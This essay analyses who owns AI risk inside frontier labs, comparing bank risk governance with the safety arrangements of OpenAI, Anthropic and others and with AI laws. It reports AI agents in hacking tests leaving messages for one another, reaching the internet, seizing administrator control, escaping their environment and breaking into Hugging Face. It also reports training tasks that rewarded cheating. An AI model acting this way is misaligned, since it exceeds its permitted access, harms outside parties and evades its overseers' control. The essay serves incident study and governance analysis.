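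OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI wanted to integrate safety work with the development of its most advanced models and have it shape decisions about them earlier. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, placed the change in "a long line of safety exits and team disbandments".

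In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over its duties, divided by subject. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that the company had described the change as streamlining before its share sale. OpenAI then denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

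Both accounts have senior people in charge of separate subjects. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, objected that no single team now saw the whole picture. That would matter most for a danger that crosses subjects, such as a model that improves its own ability to hack. On OpenAI's account, Jain would be responsible for noticing it. Banks have a similar arrangement, with specialists for each kind of risk and one person above them. Naming a senior person for biological risk may even make accountability clearer than when a whole team shared it. None of this shows how much of the risk belongs to the research leads.

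The strongest arguments for embedding safety staff in research teams are about timing and knowledge. Safety staff who work beside Priya can object to a training task before she has spent a month using it, and she will find it harder to think of safety as another department's job. Putting research and safety under one vice president also fits Schuett's advice not to split responsibility between executives.

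Safety staff are likely to lose some independence if they work for an executive who is responsible for the progress of research. She will be held accountable for any delay that a safety objection causes, and she also decides whether to take the objection further. Staff who work for her every day may also come to share her view, as Arndorfer and Minto feared would happen to banks' risk staff. She may still make good decisions, but the company needs someone outside research who can hear objections that the research organisation has rejected. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee could do this if objections reach it.

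Embedding safety researchers may not restore ownership either. An embedded researcher could become the person who does safety for Priya's team, much as ANZ's desk risk managers took over duties from its traders. Chen's stated aim was to give safety work more influence over research decisions. That influence is worth having, but OpenAI could have increased it without making research leads answer for the risks of their own projects, and vice versa.

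Anthropic says that in the spring of 2026, as part of a company-wide effort to improve security, it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

This looks like a better way to build ownership, since engineers who have spent weeks repairing weak systems may be quicker to notice weaknesses in their own. The exit criteria also gave each team a reason to do the job well. But the reassignment was temporary, and Anthropic gives no figures on whether the teams were more careful afterwards. Anthropic accepts in its published safety goals that many of them need people to work together across departments and reporting lines. A goal without an owner can easily become "everyone's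 business", as risk did at ANZ.

None of these reorganisations is a fair comparison of central and embedded teams, because models were becoming more capable at the same time and no company has published a measure of how careful its researchers were before and after. The early warning signs of the July accident appeared in May and June, before the reported merger of safety and research, so the merger cannot be why OpenAI missed them.

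### Who could have stopped the tests at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its AI agents, models that act by themselves using software tools, could hack computer systems. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published the same day. The press concentrated on how the agents did it, but the technical report also covers who was in a position to stop them.

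Staff saw trouble several times before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Around 26 May, OpenAI says, "an internal team" observed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June an alert led responders to one of the hacking tests, where agents were again exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared software store. They took the store offline and made repairs. When the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the agents' message board, about six weeks after the internal team had seen agents using it.

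Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, which is fair. It doesn't follow that the researchers had left safety to somebody else. The advice of 27 June fits at least three explanations:

- The researchers running the test could have stopped it, but took the advice without thinking further about the danger. This would be close to abdication.
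- The on-call staff in effect had the decision and got it wrong. The researchers would then have followed the company's procedure, and the failure would be one of the specialists.
- Nobody was sure whose decision it was, so advice from the on-call staff settled the matter by default. This would be blurred accountability.

In its account of that day, OpenAI doesn't say who received the advice or whether the researchers had been worried. Its plans slightly support the third explanation. The company promises "clear visibility and ownership" for safety, security and alignment concerns. It says it will specify which teams must join the response to a misbehaving model, and clarify who can pause a run, isolate systems or approve a restart. OpenAI would have little reason to clarify these rights if everybody already understood them, although companies routinely promise clearer ownership after almost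 any accident.

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety incident and security incident, so a response may need people from alignment, safety, security and model training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. If so, any confusion was most plausibly between groups of specialists who could each claim part of the problem, and telling researchers to take more ownership would not solve it. A bank has the same difficulty when both compliance and operational risk staff could be responsible for handling a fraud.

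OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly to monitor employees' use of coding agents rather than research. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Researchers may have thought that somebody was watching the tests, which would be reliance on specialists, or that the tests were sealed off and didn't need watching, which would not.

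OpenAI has since adopted a rule that partly avoids the question of ownership. When a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to shut down tests automatically if nobody responds. That would be a good safeguard, because alerting three teams at once could encourage each to wait for the others, as the partners in Cymek's control-room experiments did. But somebody still has to decide when to restart, and the tests that resumed on 7 July show that this decision can matter a great deal.

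An outside review might have established who made each decision. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, wrote a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period begins with the restart, so it leaves out the warnings of May and June. OpenAI says it is continuing a separate review of its process for responding to such incidents.

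### Anthropic's partners and environment owners

In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company ran the test environment and had left internet access open by mistake.

Anthropic seems to have shared responsibility for the safeguard with the outside company. That company controlled the setting that failed, but Anthropic had chosen to supply models with their usual protections against hacking turned down. Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the set-up of the environment. Its spring security campaign had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. This seems to be a risk that was on nobody's list, much like Alliance Bank's technology, rather than one that Anthropic's researchers had consciously left to safety staff.

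Anthropic now asks outside testers to commit to a set of practices, including having the model probe the test environment for weaknesses before the evaluation starts. This makes the testers' duties clear, but Anthropic is still responsible for checking whether they have carried them out, for the reason the PRA gave when it fined TSB's former chief information officer over a supplier's work.

Anthropic calls the people who build its training tasks "environment owners". According to the company, by spring 2026 they were producing environments faster than its review system could vet them, and in April it froze changes for about a month. Central teams rebuilt the shared software and the review process, while the owners had to test and fix the environments they had made. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used again. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments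 in use for problems, including rewards for cheating and tasks that didn't work.

On paper, this is close to the three lines model. But the central check sometimes failed because human reviewers dismissed valid warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use for longer.

A critic might compare Helen to the owners who produced more than the reviewers could handle. These owners may have worked carelessly because they expected reviewers to catch their mistakes. They may equally have been under pressure to produce a lot quickly, or have built tasks whose faults were hard to see in advance. Anthropic's post doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right, but the company probably has records that do. It could count the faults in each owner's environments before central review and check whether the number rose when reviewers became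 better at catching them. Giving each owner that count would also provide the individual feedback that kept people careful in Cymek's experiments.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank that lends to a fraudster loses its own money, but much of the harm from an AI accident falls on other people. The agents in the July tests damaged some of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customers and products were unaffected. Schuett, who is mainly interested in harm to people and society, observes that the risk departments of big technology companies mostly deal with business risks such as lawsuits and bad publicity.

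This changes the argument about moral hazard. In the earlier example, checking a deal cost Helen's unit 1 and cut the chance of a serious flaw by 8 percentage points. A flaw cost the bank 100, of which her unit bore 25, so she checked her deals if there was no risk department. Suppose that a flaw in Priya's model also does harm worth 100, but 90 of it falls on outsiders and her team bears a quarter of the rest. Checking then saves her team only

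0.08 × 2.5 = 0.2,

a fifth of what it costs. If she thought only of her team's results, she would not check even in a company with no safety staff. The specialists could not make her any less careful, and every flaw they caught would be a clear gain. With these numbers both the weaker and the stronger claim are false, and the company's real problem is that harm to other people costs it too little.

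Many researchers care about strangers. Suppose Priya minds harming outsiders as much as she would mind a further loss of 20 to her team. Checking is now worth 0.08 × 22.5 = 1.8 to her, so she would check if there were no safety staff. But she would stop once she believed that the safety staff caught more than about 44% of flaws. Relying on researchers' consciences therefore brings back the moral hazard, and it may be harder to correct than Helen's, because the bank can charge Helen's unit for each flaw that the risk department finds, while a caught flaw harms nobody and so need not trouble Priya's conscience.

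Risk ownership is also harder to apply when the harm falls outside the company, because no research lead can bear the consequences of an attack on another company. Her employer can only impose its own penalties, such as taking away her bonus or her control of a project. A bank's board may decide how much fraud to tolerate because the bank pays for the losses, but an AI company's board that sets a similar limit is partly deciding how much risk other people should accept.

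The other important difference is that nobody yet knows how to do some of the safety work. The head of lending can buy a stricter identity check from a supplier, but if Priya asks the safety staff how to stop her model from cheating, she may learn that they have only partial methods. Anthropic had been trying to prevent reward hacking for several generations of models and still found faults in its training environments. Robinson has called for "new science" to keep powerful systems under control when they act on their own.

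An investigator should be slower to accuse a research lead of abdication than a lending manager. If the research lead's model misbehaves in a way that no available test could have found, she may have done everything a careful owner could do. But she also faces a decision that the head of lending rarely does, which is whether to keep training a more capable model when the safety specialists can't tell her how to make it safe. They can explain how uncertain they are, and a more senior executive may have to make the final choice. The research lead would still be abdicating if she assumed that the safety team would find an answer in time and carried on without raising the question.

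## Who owns risk under AI laws and company safety frameworks

Whether a research lead such as Priya has a duty to raise these questions depends partly on the written rules of her company and its regulators. Those rules could assign ownership of a model's risks to the people who build it, central safety staff, a named executive or the company as a whole. Among the main documents, only the EU's clearly assigns it to the people who run research.

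### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which broadly means large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice from 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute hosts online, assumes that only 5 to 15 companies will have these duties. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply with the Act in another way, and the European Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026.

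Companies that sign the code agree to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk:

- **Ownership** goes to executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product. They pass parts of it down to the managers of particular research areas or products.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
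- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the board or another independent body.
- **Oversight** goes to a board committee or another independent body.

The first three match the three lines of defence, and the fourth matches the board above them. A company that follows this arrangement, adapted to its risks, is presumed to have met the requirement to define responsibilities clearly. Smaller companies can use simpler versions.

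At a company that followed the code, the head of research would own the risk from Priya's model and would probably assign part of it to Priya or her manager. Ownership includes managing the response to serious incidents, so the head of research could not leave an accident during testing entirely to the security team. The company must also give everyone with an assigned responsibility suitable staff, money, information and computing power, so an owner who lacked the means to test her model would have grounds to demand them.

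However, the code divides responsibility for risk assessment in a confusing way. Owners manage the risk assessment process, but the executive in charge of support and monitoring is responsible for "conducting risk assessments". In the Basel Committee's guidance for banks, the business assesses its own risks and the second line challenges the result. The code's division is understandable because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes rare skills, but it also makes it easier for Priya to believe that assessing her model is somebody else's job.

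A second weakness is that owners may face few personal consequences if they manage a risk badly. The code's definition of ownership covers managing the risk but not bearing the consequences. The closest provision lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking among the signs of a healthy risk culture. A company could therefore name its head of research as the owner and still base her pay entirely on delivering capable models on time. Australian banks, by contrast, must be able to cut an accountable executive's deferred pay.

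The rule on who may do the monitoring could affect OpenAI, which put research and safety under one vice president in July 2026. If she is responsible for research, she can't be the monitoring executive under the code's standard arrangement. OpenAI would then have to give that role to another executive or show that a different arrangement also met the code.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, took effect on 8 July. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months:

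1. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that appoints some of the directors.

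This makes it fairly clear who answers for the decision at the top. But the Responsible Scaling Officer does more than a typical second-line officer. They approve decisions about models, interpret the policy, oversee the resources for implementing it and receive reports that colleagues have broken it. Like a risk officer with a veto, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares in the decision, so after a serious accident the two executives could each point to the other's approval.

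The board and the Trust must also explicitly approve any report that relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This argument resembles the excuse that somebody else would have done it, which Thompson rejected, so the extra scrutiny is welcome. But spreading the decision over two executives and two bodies also makes it harder to say who is to blame for a bad one.

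Neither the steps for risk reports nor the policy's governance rules give research leads a duty of their own. The experts who write the assessment may work in research teams, but the policy doesn't require them to.

Anthropic also plans to monitor its researchers' work centrally once AI can automate much of its research. It would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. If the search found most of Priya's faulty training tasks, she would have the same reason as Helen to check less carefully, unless Anthropic told her what it had found.

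### Who decides at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions more clearly. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the decisions and, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), can reverse them.

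The specialists don't make the decision, but they prepare much of the case for it. For GPT-5, central staff on the Preparedness team compiled the safeguards report that the advisory group considered. This is similar to a bank's risk department writing up the lending team's fraud controls itself. Priya might know more about a safeguard's weaknesses than anyone who contributed to such a report, but these steps don't require her to sign it.

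These roles may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The code requires a company's safety framework to describe how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk. In its section on this subject, the *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section does not name a head of research or a research manager as the owner of any risk, though it refers readers to the Preparedness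 Framework for more detail.

An employee who read the public version of OpenAI's framework to find out who owns the risk from Priya's model would find only the name of a legal entity. OpenAI may have told European regulators more, because the code lets companies publish only a summary of their frameworks.

The same document lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the heads of information security and compliance, the general counsel and the executive leadership. All except the executive leadership have safety, security or legal roles. Job titles go out of date, however, and OpenAI reorganised its safety teams within three months of publishing the document.

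### Google DeepMind and other companies

The Future of Life Institute compared several companies' frameworks with the EU code in November 2025. Its account of Google DeepMind's governance draws on an older version of that company's framework. Under that version, corporate councils reviewed and approved the response when a model reached a warning threshold, and one of them, the AGI Safety Council, periodically reviewed how the company was applying the framework. Although a council can make sound decisions, giving it this role does not make clear which person would be accountable for a bad one.

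The comparison found other arrangements at Meta and xAI. At Meta, research and product teams reviewed the results of risk assessments before a leadership team made the decision, so the people who had built the model saw the evidence. It was unclear who was on the leadership team. xAI's framework went further and provided for "risk owners", who had to reduce the risks they were given. But the Future of Life Institute could find no internal body at xAI to support, monitor or oversee them, so there was a first line of defence but little sign of a second or third.

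The comparison itself shows how easy it is to overlook ownership. It has separate headings for decisions, challenge, audit and oversight, but none for ownership, and it discusses xAI's risk owners under the challenge heading.

The Basel guidance makes banks' business units accountable for their risks, so a manager who abdicates that responsibility departs from the guidance. AI companies' published approval procedures mostly contain no equivalent rule, so Priya may be following her company's procedure if she leaves catastrophic risk to the safety staff. Defenders of the three lines model who blame the failures at banks on poor application would have a weaker case at AI companies, unless the companies' unpublished job descriptions make research leads accountable for their risks.

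### State laws and the White House accord

American state laws put their duties on the developer as a company. California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also covers incident reports and whistleblowers, and exempts smaller companies from some requirements. Anthropic approves of the flexibility the law gives developers in how they carry it out, and uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply.

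New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that company frameworks served as a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the EU's AI Act. Anthropic published the first such framework, and 11 other companies have followed. A law that requires companies to publish their frameworks will not give research leads a duty if the frameworks themselves don't.

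The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In a bank, internal controls are usually the first line's job, so the accord could lead a company to give its research managers more of that work. It could equally lead the company to hire a central controls team.

| Document | Who has the duty or makes the decision | Duty on research managers |
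|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Executives who run research or product own the risk | Yes, for their own areas |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None in the approval steps |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Leadership, advised by safety leaders | None in the approval steps |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Two OpenAI companies | None in the section on responsibility |
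| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as described in 2025 | Corporate councils | None reported |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Left to the company |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company | Left to the company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Left to the company |
| White House accord | The company, with an external auditor and a board committee | Left to the company |

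### Auditors without owners

The Illinois law and the accord both add oversight. Critics of the three lines of defence might expect the same result as at banks, where boards took comfort from layers of oversight while managers neglected their risks.

An annual audit is unlikely to make Priya careless. She makes decisions about training tasks every week, and the audit would catch few of her mistakes, so she would have little reason to rely on it. The greater danger is that it would falsely reassure people further away, such as directors, customers and legislators. An auditor could correctly confirm that the company published its framework, that the right committee met and that the right executives signed, even while Priya's tasks were teaching her model to cheat.

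How much an audit reassures people should therefore depend on what the auditor examined. Anthropic has two kinds of outside review. In the first, a third party checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Under the company's policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the second, a reviewer examines the reasoning in a risk report and publishes any disagreements. Anthropic must commission the second kind only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic gave the Trust that power in April (Anthropic, 2026). A clean result from the first kind of review is much weaker evidence that the models are safe than a clean result from the second.

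There are still good reasons to want more auditing. In the 2025 comparison, Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention audits, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's audits mainly covered security. The studies of internal audit at ordinary companies were also fairly encouraging, but the business units in those studies had managers who could act on the auditors' findings. If an auditor tells an AI company that a tenth of its training tasks reward cheating, somebody has to decide which tasks to withdraw and whether to retrain the model. If nobody owns the risk, the finding may go to the safety team, which can study the problem but may not control the training run.

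An auditor could help find such gaps by asking research and safety staff who is accountable for a model still in training. Conflicting answers would be an audit finding, even if every committee had met on time.

### Can companies assign ownership themselves?

Defenders of laws aimed at the company can reply that legislators don't need to name an owner for each risk. If a company has to pay for the harm its models do, its managers have a reason to give each risk to whoever can best control it. They know the organisation better than a legislator does, and they can change the arrangement when they reorganise. They might conclude, perhaps correctly, that a strong central team would prevent accidents more cheaply than research leads would.

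The reply works only if the company expects to pay for most of the harm. Suppose that naming research leads as owners, giving them time for the work and enforcing the duty would cost a company $2 million a year. It would cut the yearly chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm from 5% to 2%, which is worth $3 million. If the company expects to bear a share *s* of the harm, it has a financial reason to act when

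0.03 × *s* × $100 million > $2 million.

That requires *s* to be more than two-thirds. A company that bears a tenth of the harm saves only $300,000, so it will change nothing. Even a strict liability law may fail for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

A company can also be fully responsible for publishing a good framework without having to pay for much of the harm an accident causes. The reply is therefore a better defence of liability laws than of laws about transparency or audits.

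Company liability also has to affect individuals personally before it changes what they do. If a company pays a large penalty and then rewards an employee for finishing a project early, that employee has no more reason to be careful than before. British banks could already be fined when Parliament decided to hold senior managers personally responsible as well.

A law could combine the two approaches by letting each company choose its risk owners but requiring it to record their names. For every model, the company would name the person who can stop training, the person who can stop testing and the person who decides on release, and update the list whenever it reorganised. An auditor could check the list in an afternoon. To make these people full owners of the risk, the company would also have to decide what each of them stands to lose.
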